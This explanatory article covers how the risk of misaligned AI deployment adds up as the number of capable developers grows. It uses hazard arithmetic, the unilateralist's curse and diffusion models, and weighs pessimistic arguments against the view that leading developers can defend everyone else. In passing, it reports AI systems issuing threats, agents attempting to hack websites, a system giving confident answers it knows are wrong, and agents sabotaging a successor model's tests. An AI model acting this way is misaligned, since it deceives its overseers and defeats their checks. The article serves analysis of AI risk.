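# Falling risk per AI developer against a growing number of capable developers

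## How risk adds up across many AI developers

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers don't write out a modern system's behaviour line by line. They train it on large amounts of data and on feedback about its answers, which can instil the wrong goals. Misalignment may be a nuisance in a chatbot, but many researchers fear it could be catastrophic in a system capable enough to resist human control.

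The total risk from misaligned AI depends on how many actors can build or run a capable system and how likely each of them is to deploy a misaligned one. The number of actors tends to grow, because training gets cheaper and some companies release their models for anyone to download. The risk per actor may fall as alignment methods improve. Whether the world is getting safer depends on which of these changes faster, and researchers disagree about that. The arithmetic for combining them leaves much less room for disagreement, and most of it predates AI.

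### What counts as a misaligned deployment

Misaligned deployment means putting a misaligned system into use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, defines such a system broadly as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole. One of its examples is an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally produced threats nobody intended, including a message to one user about blackmail and hacking. A chatbot can do little beyond producing text, but companies now also run agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), misaligned agents have already attempted to hack government websites and outside companies.

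Misuse is a separate problem from misalignment. It happens when a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and the system may be working exactly as designed, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out. Misalignment can cause harm even when everyone involved means well. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, the example of misuse is an AI system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure, and the example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checks. DeepMind's definition of misalignment is deliberately narrow, covering only systems that knowingly go against the developer's intent. A wider definition is more useful for adding up risk, because a catastrophe caused by an unintended goal is just as bad if the system didn't know it was going against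 that intent.

Misuse and misalignment can occur together. Someone might strip the protections from a model to commit fraud, which is misuse, and then find that the resulting agent does things they never asked for, which is misalignment.

"Deployment" also includes a developer's internal use of a model, so a company cannot bring its risk to zero just by keeping a model off the market. A developer that hands its own research over to AI agents has deployed them, even if no customer ever uses them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a scenario in which misaligned agents sabotage the tests of their successor, and the developer fails to notice that the successor is also misaligned and puts it to work inside the company with too few restraints.

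One premise of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is that misaligned systems may be "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway", since a system can be useful and profitable while its faults stay hidden. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) groups the possible routes to such a deployment by the developers' role. A team may fail to recognise that its system is or will become misaligned, it may know and permit the deployment, or no single team may have primary responsibility for the technology. An actor's chance of a misaligned deployment includes all of these routes, so both ignorance and recklessness raise it.

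### Capable actors and hazard

A capable actor is any company, state, group or person able to build, adapt or run an AI system that could cause a catastrophe if misaligned. Building a leading model from scratch takes enormous computing power, which few organisations can pay for. Adapting an existing model costs far less, and anyone with suitable hardware can adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters can be downloaded. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at the time, are therefore only some of the capable actors, and their share shrinks once outsiders can download a model with a dangerous capability.

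The natural unit for the risk each actor adds is the hazard, which is the rate, per month or per year, at which a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. The concept comes from reliability theory, which nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers used to set their rates. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, compares the hazard to a speedometer, where a reading of 45 miles an hour describes one instant and may be different the next.

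The economist Li Gan applies the idea to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which analyzes how regulators might slow AI development. Gan takes the catastrophe to be an irreversible loss of human control and splits the hazard into two parts. "State hazard" comes from keeping a model in service and builds up for as long as the model runs. "Step hazard" comes from moving to a stronger model, which may behave in ways its makers did not foresee, and it grows with the size of the jump in capability. Someone who only runs a downloaded model contributes state hazard, while a frontier developer contributes both.

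The per-actor hazard, p, is the hazard that one actor contributes. Nobody can measure p directly. NIST explains that, for ordinary products, the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures engineers have observed, not how many units they have tested. No AI catastrophe has happened so far, so values of p in this field are judgements, or assumptions that a modeller makes to see what follows.

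### From one actor to many

Suppose that N capable actors each have a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that what happens to one has no bearing on what happens to another. One actor gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. Two actors both do so with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one fails is whatever is left:

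P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With five actors at 1% risk each, the combined risk is 4.9%, close to the 5% that simple addition gives. With a hundred actors at 1% each, it is 63%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to well-meaning people who decide separately whether to take a step that would affect everyone. Here p is the chance that any one of them mistakes a harmful step for a good one. In one of the paper's cases, p is about 16%. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is already about half, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. The paper's historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people were in a position to introduce them in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two brought from England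 in 1859.

The yearly formula is awkward when risk changes from month to month, so modellers prefer a continuous version. Cut the year into n equal slices. A hazard of p a year means a chance of about p/n in each slice, so the actor survives the whole year with probability (1 − p/n)^n. As the slices get thinner, that approaches e^(−p), where e is about 2.718. For several actors the survival chances multiply, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents:

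e^(−p₁) × e^(−p₂) × … × e^(−p_N) = e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N))

When a system fails as soon as any one component fails, engineers multiply the components' chances of survival and add their failure rates. Likewise, the aggregate hazard from AI is the sum of each actor's hazard, p. With N actors, this equals N times the average p, even if the actors differ.

Over a longer period, adding up the aggregate hazard month by month gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the period is then

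P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan illustrates this with a hazard of 1% a month. Over twelve months, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12, which puts the chance of a catastrophe during that year at about 11%. The two numbers are nearly equal when small but diverge as they grow. A 75% probability, for example, corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, so a cumulative hazard above 1 does not mean that a catastrophe is certain.

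H sums over actors and over time, so small risks can add up across both. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens pose the same problem. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* notes that the pandemic risk from one facility in one year is probably low, but much higher across many facilities and years. It also notes that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each of 14 laboratories had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape each year (an invented figure), ten years of work would give H = 0.14 and a 13% chance of at least one escape.

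Even if a safety rule limits each company's risk, the total risk still grows with the number of companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each frontier company may incur, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. If three companies each ran the maximum allowed risk for a year, together they would produce H = 0.36, a 30% chance of catastrophe. Ten companies would produce H = 1.2, a 70% chance.

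Whether each additional developer adds its whole p to the total is a modelling choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI companies, summing their hazards and assuming that a catastrophe at any one company wipes out the stakes of all. Its baseline divides a fixed total among the companies, however many there are, to isolate how competition changes their behaviour. In another version, each company has a separate hazard, and the total rises with every company added, from one up to five, in the cases calculated.

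### The break-even condition

Let the number of capable actors be multiplied by a each year, and the average per-actor hazard by b. After t years the aggregate hazard is

N × p × (ab)^t

where N and p are the starting values. It falls only when ab is below 1. If the number of actors grows by half every year, a is 1.5, and the average p has to fall by more than a third every year to bring the total down. If the number doubles yearly, p has to more than halve yearly. Put in terms of time, the halving time of p must be shorter than the doubling time of N.

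The condition affects the long-run chance of a catastrophe as well as whether risk rises or falls next year. Suppose the aggregate hazard starts at 5% a year. If ab stays at 0.8 permanently, the cumulative hazard never passes 0.22, and the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is about 20%. If ab is exactly 1, the hazard stays at 5% a year, and the chance of a catastrophe reaches 92% after fifty years and keeps rising. Each developer's risk can be falling steadily in both cases.

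The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative, not estimates. Five actors each start with a hazard p of 1% a year, so the aggregate hazard is 5% a year. The number of actors doubles every year, and p halves every two years. After four years there are 80 actors at 0.25% each, so the aggregate hazard has quadrupled to 20% a year even though each actor's hazard has fallen by a factor of four. The number of actors is multiplied by a = 2 each year and p by b ≈ 0.71, so the aggregate hazard is multiplied by ab ≈ 1.41. If both factors change smoothly, the cumulative hazard over the four years is about 0.43, which means a 35% chance of catastrophe in that period.

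### When the actors differ

The example so far treats all the actors as equally careful. Real ones are not, and the differences can matter more than the average.

Suppose instead that there are two groups of developers. The careful group has five members, each with a hazard that starts at 1% a year and halves every year, which is faster progress than in the example above. The careless group, whose members are the most likely to deploy a misaligned system, starts with one developer. It doubles in size every year, and each member's hazard stays at 5% a year.

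| Year | Hazard from the five careful actors | Careless actors | Hazard from careless actors | Aggregate hazard per year | Average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.013 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.006 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.8% |

At the start the two groups contribute equally. After four years the five careful actors account for less than half a percent of the total rate, which has risen from 0.10 to about 0.80 a year. If those rates held for a full year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10% at the start and 55% at the end. The average p has more than doubled because the newcomers all joined the careless group, though no actor became less careful.

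Data on the five careful companies alone would show a sixteenfold improvement. Yet even if those companies had reached perfect safety in year four, the aggregate hazard would still have been 0.80. If the careless actors had instead halved their hazard just once over the four years, from 5% to 2.5%, the total would have been about 0.40. To keep their own contribution from growing, they would have had to halve their hazard every year, as the careful five did.

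So the average frontier developer is a poor guide to the total risk. Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their well-meaning decision-makers, whose average judgement may be accurate even though the most optimistic member decides whether the step is taken. With AI developers, the number of careless ones also matters, since sixteen careless developers are sixteen times as dangerous as one.

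The example's result follows from assuming that the careless group doubles every year and learns nothing. Both assumptions can be tested against evidence. If latecomers acquired the careful companies' methods along with their capabilities, the figures in the last column would fall.

### What the formula assumes

Multiplying N by p also rests on three simplifications.

One assumption is that developers' failures are independent, so that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. That might be wrong, because developers who copy one another's methods or build on the same model can share a flaw and fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

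Another assumption is that no early developer ends the danger for everyone, so each new developer adds its full risk no matter how well earlier ones have done. That might be wrong, because the first developer to build a powerful and well-aligned system could use it to protect the world from careless developers that come later.

The formula also treats the capability level at which a system becomes dangerous as fixed, and N counts every developer above that level. This might be wrong because defences improve too. A system that could overwhelm the defences of 2026 may pose little threat to a world with much stronger ones.

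## The view that growing numbers will outrun safety gains

Some researchers expect the break-even condition to fail. They argue that building a dangerous AI system takes less money and skill every year, while making one safe stays hard. Because a single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe, they are not much reassured by improvement among the best developers.

### Building gets easier and safety does not

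Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made this argument in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He jokingly proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the "minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every eighteen months. The name refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He reasoned that someone with enough computing power can create a powerful AI without a deep theory of how it works, but the extra power would not help them give it the goals they want. Yudkowsky therefore considered any technology that adds computing power a net harm.

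If we take the joke literally and set the threshold at an IQ of 160, each one-point drop would add about a third to the number of people above it. That is growth of roughly 20% a year, so the average p would have to fall by about 17% a year to keep the total steady.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) forecasts much faster growth in N. It lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will kill everyone. One is that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Going from one capable actor to six in two years multiplies N by about 2.4 a year, so the average p would have to fall by almost 60% a year to compensate. Yudkowsky doesn't derive the figures, so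 they are best read as a guess about the pace.

He adds that if every powerful actor held back, weaker ones would still become able to build dangerous AI later, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He also argues that building only weak, safe systems doesn't help. A sponge is safe, he writes, but building one does not stop a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

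Yudkowsky also gives a reason why p might fall slowly. Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures, and nobody would be left to study the failure of a system that kills everyone. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but he expects some problems to appear only at dangerous levels of capability. Alignment therefore has to work on what he calls the "first critical try".

### The gap between unsafe and safe AI

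The pessimistic case doesn't require alignment to be that hard. Asya Bergal, in *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), a short essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes a world where very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Bergal lists the conditions that would make this likely:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress depends more on software than on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. A good idea can then spread to people who could never afford a giant data centre.
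- Individuals' access to compute grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a fairly direct extension of existing techniques.
- Organisations can't keep their software secret for long, whether because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it.

Bergal offers these as conditions to watch for and doesn't claim that they hold. The worry came from the state of machine learning in 2020, when large organisations made most of the advances but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers valued openness, and a company that became secretive risked losing recruits. Bergal also describes a variant in which safe AGI comes first but can't protect people from the unsafe systems that follow.

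Such a gap is more dangerous the longer it lasts and the more actors enter during it. AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme on AI risk, suggests that developers may not be able to close it in advance, because safety researchers may need the risky systems themselves as test beds. Its main example of fast entry is GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. About a year after OpenAI announced it, the Chinese company Huawei released a model of comparable size, and within another half a year roughly six developers had done so. Models of similar size can differ in quality, though, and some researchers judged the Chinese models of the time to be significantly worse.

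The same introduction gives two reasons newcomers might deploy anyway. A developer that cuts corners keeps the gains from being early but bears only a small share of the risk to the world. It may also reason that a rival's system would be worse than its own. Neither motive requires ill will. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), Yudkowsky remarks that people who destroyed the world would probably be very surprised to learn they had done it.

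### Why one actor in a large crowd matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts from the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, since persuading colleagues to stay quiet would have meant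 telling them why, and others would have found the method themselves. Governments couldn't have eliminated glass, metal and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are ruined and there is a police state, while in the pessimistic one society breaks up into warring factions.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this as a condition in which states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a small "apocalyptic residual" who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is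 true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

How many attackers must fail for civilisation to survive depends on how much damage each can do. Bostrom imagines a world in which a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

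He also argues that making people somewhat less dangerous would help little. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one such person or thousands. If the plausible numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over three orders of magnitude, halving the number of such people covers about a tenth of that range. Over six orders of magnitude, it covers about a twentieth.

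This part of Bostrom's case is about misuse by people who want to cause harm. Misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe with far fewer people involved. If one person in a million would deliberately use a doomsday device, a million owners would include about one such user on average. If each deployment of an AI system carried a 1% chance of catastrophic misalignment, a hundred well-intentioned deployers would cause one catastrophe on average.

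Bostrom's closest parallel to misalignment is an accident like the 1954 Castle Bravo test. American physicists expected the hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not contribute. Bostrom imagines a similar error about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. He suggests that even leaders who knew of a 1% chance of ending all life might have gone ahead with the first nuclear test for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. With such a technology, a cautious first actor would help only if no "onrush of incautious actors" followed.

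### How the most optimistic actor decides

Even careful people can supply that onrush if they must judge a danger for themselves. The unilateralist's curse, the name that Bostrom and colleagues give to the problem behind Australia's rabbits, shows how. Imagine several developers, each deciding whether to deploy a system that would in fact do more harm than good:

1. The deployment has a true value, V, which is the same whoever goes ahead. Here V is −1, so everyone should hold back.
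2. Nobody knows V. Each developer sees V plus a random error, which is as likely to be too hopeful as too gloomy and has a typical size (standard deviation) of 1.
3. Each developer deploys if its own estimate is above zero, so it deploys by mistake when its error exceeds 1. With normally distributed errors, that gives the 16% chance used earlier.
4. One deployment is enough, so the highest estimate settles the matter.

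The average error stays near zero as more developers join, but the largest error grows, even though no developer in the model is selfish or biased. With five developers, the largest error is about 1.2 on average, enough to make the harmful deployment look good to somebody. With a hundred, it is about 2.5. Stuart Armstrong explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that auctions have the same structure. The winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else valued the item less.

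If better safety testing halved the typical error, each developer's chance of a mistaken deployment would drop from 16% to about 2%, and it would take about thirty developers instead of four for the chance of at least one mistake to reach 50%. So the model doesn't show that growth in the number of developers must outweigh safety gains. But those gains depend on newcomers having the better tests and acting on them, since a developer that skips testing can be as wrong as before.

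Developers could also correct for the curse by demanding a margin of safety. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when beneficial steps are as common as harmful ones, actors should proceed only if their estimate exceeds about half a standard deviation when there are two of them, or a whole one when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the curse weakens when actors learn from what others chose to do. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideal reasoners could manage this but doubt that real people usually can. A developer also can't learn from a rival's restraint unless it knows that the rival could have deployed and chose not to.

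### Why more actors make a pause harder

A growing number of capable developers can raise the danger even before anyone deploys a misaligned system. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit with which Yudkowsky is associated, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the spread of AI raises the risk of losing control because a joint pause becomes harder as more actors can do frontier development. A model that is useless as a weapon can still add to this risk if it helps its owners do AI research.

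A pause reverses the unilateralist's curse, since any one participant can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him, which one giantess refused to do. If each actor independently had a 95% chance of keeping to a pause for a year, the pause would have an 86% chance of lasting the year with three actors and a 36% chance with twenty. Real participants would watch and influence one another, so the chance could fall more slowly as the number of actors grows, or faster if one defection set off others.

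Barnett and Scher don't think limiting the number of developers would be enough. They rate the risk of losing control as high both in a world of lightly regulated companies, where capabilities spread, and under a single American government project that kept its technology from spreading. They rate it as low only if countries coordinate a halt. They argue that nobody yet knows how to shape the goals of a very capable system, so even a lone developer would be dangerous.

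Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) defend an extreme version of that idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current techniques. On that view, every builder's chance of catastrophe would be close to 100%. Careful developers would be almost as dangerous as careless ones, and extra developers would mainly make the catastrophe happen sooner and make it harder to agree to stop.

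People who favour different strategies also worry about proliferation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make misuse by rogue actors easier. They propose that states deter one another from pursuing destabilising AI projects.

### The argument premise by premise

The holders of this view differ in emphasis, but a combined version of their argument runs as follows.

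1. *One misaligned deployment can cause a catastrophe that nobody else can contain.* This is an empirical claim about attack and defence. Smaller incidents bear on it, but no one can test it directly.
2. *The number of capable actors keeps growing.* This is empirical and the easiest premise to check, because researchers can track costs and model releases.
3. *For some time, actors will be able to build dangerous systems that they can't make safe.* This is empirical too, although today's models may be a poor guide to stronger ones.
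4. *Newcomers' hazard will not fall fast enough to offset their numbers.* This depends on how the least careful actors behave, which is an empirical matter with little public data.
5. *No developer, government or agreement will stop them in time.* This is a forecast about politics as well as technology.
6. *Their failures are at least partly independent.* This is an empirical question about how much the systems share. If all of them would fail together, an extra one adds little.

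The aggregate hazard then rises for as long as the premises hold. This follows by arithmetic, so a critic has to reject a premise. The argument holds even if the number of capable developers eventually stops growing, since a few years of high hazard could be enough.

### Are careless actors too incompetent to matter?

One objection is that the people who would deploy a dangerous system carelessly are also the least able to build one. A group that can't run a proper safety test may not be able to train a leading model either. If skill and caution go together, careless developers will lag behind with weaker models, and premise 4 looks much less worrying.

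Yudkowsky's law of mad science, that the skill needed to destroy the world keeps dropping, is a direct reply to the claim that careless developers will be too weak to cause a catastrophe. He also denies that careless developers are necessarily weak. In *AGI Ruin*, he complains that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety were already leading some large organisations with many researchers and much computing power, such as Facebook's AI laboratory. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so organised, well-funded groups can want to cause mass destruction.

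AI may weaken the link between skill and caution further, because the system can supply the skill. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a "genius in everyone's pocket" that could walk people through making a biological weapon, according to the essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*. Amodei was talking about misuse, but an unskilled person who downloads a capable model and removes its restraints also gets a system they could not have built, without the skill to notice that its goals have changed.

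The objection still has some force for actors who must train their own systems, because their lack of skill delays them and gives others time to prepare. Lack of skill offers much less protection once actors can get a trained model as a file.

### Why earlier technologies did not end in disaster

The argument also seems too pessimistic when applied to nuclear weapons. When Bostrom wrote in 2019, only nine states had them, no terrorist group was thought to have ever had one, and nobody had used one in war since 1945. A pessimist in 1945 could have used the same reasoning to predict that more and more states would acquire them and that one of those states would eventually start a nuclear war.

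He replies that "we have just been lucky". Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, which kept the number of owners small, and he doubts that wise policy was the main reason. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, another LessWrong essay, likewise argues that there are few world-ending technologies because we haven't discovered more, as there is little sign that people chose not to pursue others.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is better evidence of low risk than the word "lucky" suggests. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% each year, the chance of 81 years without one would be about 0.02%, so the record all but rules out a risk that high. But at 1% a year the chance would be 44%, so nobody could tell from the record whether the risk was 1% a year or much lower.

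The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier, and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a similar objection to the idea of the curse, because much of what people now call progress began with someone defying the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem themselves, with examples such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. They answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action did good, and that this may be less true of science now.

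The right precedent for AI depends on what keeps it scarce. Uranium enrichment still takes large, conspicuous plants. *AI and Cheap Weapons* compares AI to cryptography, which governments at first controlled for its strategic value, but which became widespread once the computing power to run it was cheap. Training a leading AI model from scratch is still closer to enriching uranium, while copying a finished one is closer to cryptography.

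## The view that leading developers can protect against careless ones

The pessimistic argument assumes that nobody can contain a badly misaligned system once someone has deployed it. Some researchers agree that capable developers will multiply but reject that assumption. They expect the leading developers to stay ahead and think this lead can protect everyone else, because the leaders can use their stronger systems to build defences and governments get time to prepare. If they are right, the number of capable developers could grow a great deal without the danger growing with it.

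### How falling costs help leaders as well as followers

The fullest account of why leaders might stay ahead comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer invests in compute for training. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) computing operations, a number that depends on the price of hardware. The function f_a then turns those operations into performance, and it depends on how good the training algorithms are. Putting the two together gives

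performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same investment buys more performance every year. The computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, those two trends would cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 160-fold in four years. The actual price of training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy fell about 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

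Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. The performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher level for the same money.

They illustrate both with three actors whose budgets never change: a large company, a smaller one and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As costs fall, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. Meanwhile, the large company's models keep improving. Heim and Pilz add in a short summary of the work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, that when the smaller company reaches X, the large one has already reached a more dangerous capability, Y.

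On this model, most new dangers appear first at a few companies with very large budgets, which governments can watch much more easily than thousands of individuals. When a danger reaches those individuals, the leading companies have stronger AI to defend with. In practice, the gap between the leaders and everyone else can widen further, because leading companies also increase their spending and keep their best algorithms secret. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, released in 2023.

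### What can close the gap

Followers catch up when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task now barely improves accuracy. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, leading developers eventually lose their advantage in quality. They could still run many more copies of a model than a poorer actor, which may be enough for some kinds of defence.

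Releasing a model's weights, its trained parameters, lets others skip the investment altogether. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and a developer can't take back a file that other people have downloaded. Stealing the weights has a similar effect for the thief, and Pilz and colleagues expect that rival companies, states and major terrorist groups may try it.

Some dangerous capabilities may not take much money to develop. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a pathogen. A small laboratory might develop such a capability before any leading developer thought to look for it. Leading developers can also miss dangers in their own models, and sometimes people discover those dangers only after the public has access.

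A leading company that moves staff and computing power from capabilities to safety can shrink its own lead, because less careful rivals get a chance to catch up.

### Relative and absolute danger

Even a large lead protects people only if the danger from a system depends on how it compares with the defenders' systems. This is often true of systems that find software flaws. An AI system that can find a thousand flaws poses little threat if a stronger one has already found them and the owners have fixed them. If danger is relative in this way, only actors near the frontier count towards N.

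Other dangers are absolute, meaning that a system above some fixed capability level can cause a catastrophe however far ahead the leaders are. Nuclear missiles show why a lead may not help. During the Cold War, the American Strategic Defense Initiative aimed to make them obsolete by intercepting them in flight, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that an impermeable shield proved unfeasible despite heavy investment. If AI dangers are also absolute, N includes every developer that has ever passed the fixed level.

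The two ways of counting can give very different answers. Suppose that one developer can spend $10 billion on training a model, ten others can spend $1 billion each, a hundred can spend $100 million and a thousand can spend $10 million. Building a model with dangerous capability X costs $10 billion at first, and the price falls tenfold every three years. (All these figures are invented.)

| Year | Cost of building X | Developers who can build X | Of those, developers with at least a tenth of the leader's budget |
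|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | $1 billion | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | $100 million | 111 | 11 |
| 9 | $10 million | 1,111 | 11 |

If the leader can defend the world against anyone with less than a tenth of its budget, N stops at 11. If X is dangerous regardless of what the leader has, N is 1,111 and still growing. Safety also depends heavily on the other ten big developers, because if one of them releases its weights, thousands of people get a model that the leader's defences may not be able to stop.

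In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner similarly distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability. Her examples of fixed capabilities are helping a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage. She grants that a newer model could sometimes defend against an older one, but she wouldn't rely on that alone.

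The level of capability that counts as dangerous can rise as society becomes harder to hurt. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same released model could be above the acceptable risk threshold in one society and below it in another, depending on how well each can withstand and recover from harm. Stronger defences could therefore protect people even where the leaders' better models don't help. In the example, if defences improved enough by year six that X was no longer dangerous, the 111 developers who could build it would no longer count, and N would restart from the few who had reached something worse.

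### Using the time before a danger spreads

Toner argues that nobody can keep a fixed capability scarce for long. She compares AI to an imaginary nuclear bomb that needs less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch the few places with enough uranium. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. With AI, she says, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster often needs only a powerful laptop a couple of years later.

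She calls the time between when people can clearly foresee what the capability will let an attacker do and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Society can use this time to train the operators of power and water systems, build up disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment and prepare for large cyberattacks. Many of these measures don't require advanced AI, so they could help even if the leaders' models had no advantage over an attacker's.

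Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. Toner supports both but thinks that trying to keep capabilities scarce indefinitely would fail and would require ever more intrusive surveillance. The buffer may still be short. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, puts open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones.

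Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of dangerous tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. She is much less confident that a buffer would help against an AI system trying to take control.

### What protection does to the formula

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace how an AI system causes harm. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policy works on the first two steps, by changing which systems developers build and who can get them. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to get harder as developers multiply, and want more work on the later steps, which they call adaptation. Climate policy makes the same distinction between cutting emissions and preparing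 for a hotter world.

Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can intervene at three points:

- *Avoidance* makes the attack harder to carry out or more costly to the attacker. The company could hide its staff's contact details, and governments could threaten punishment.
- *Defence* makes the attack less likely to succeed. Staff can learn to spot false emails, and the company can let only a few people see its most sensitive files.
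- *Remedy* limits the damage after a successful attack. The company might plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful.

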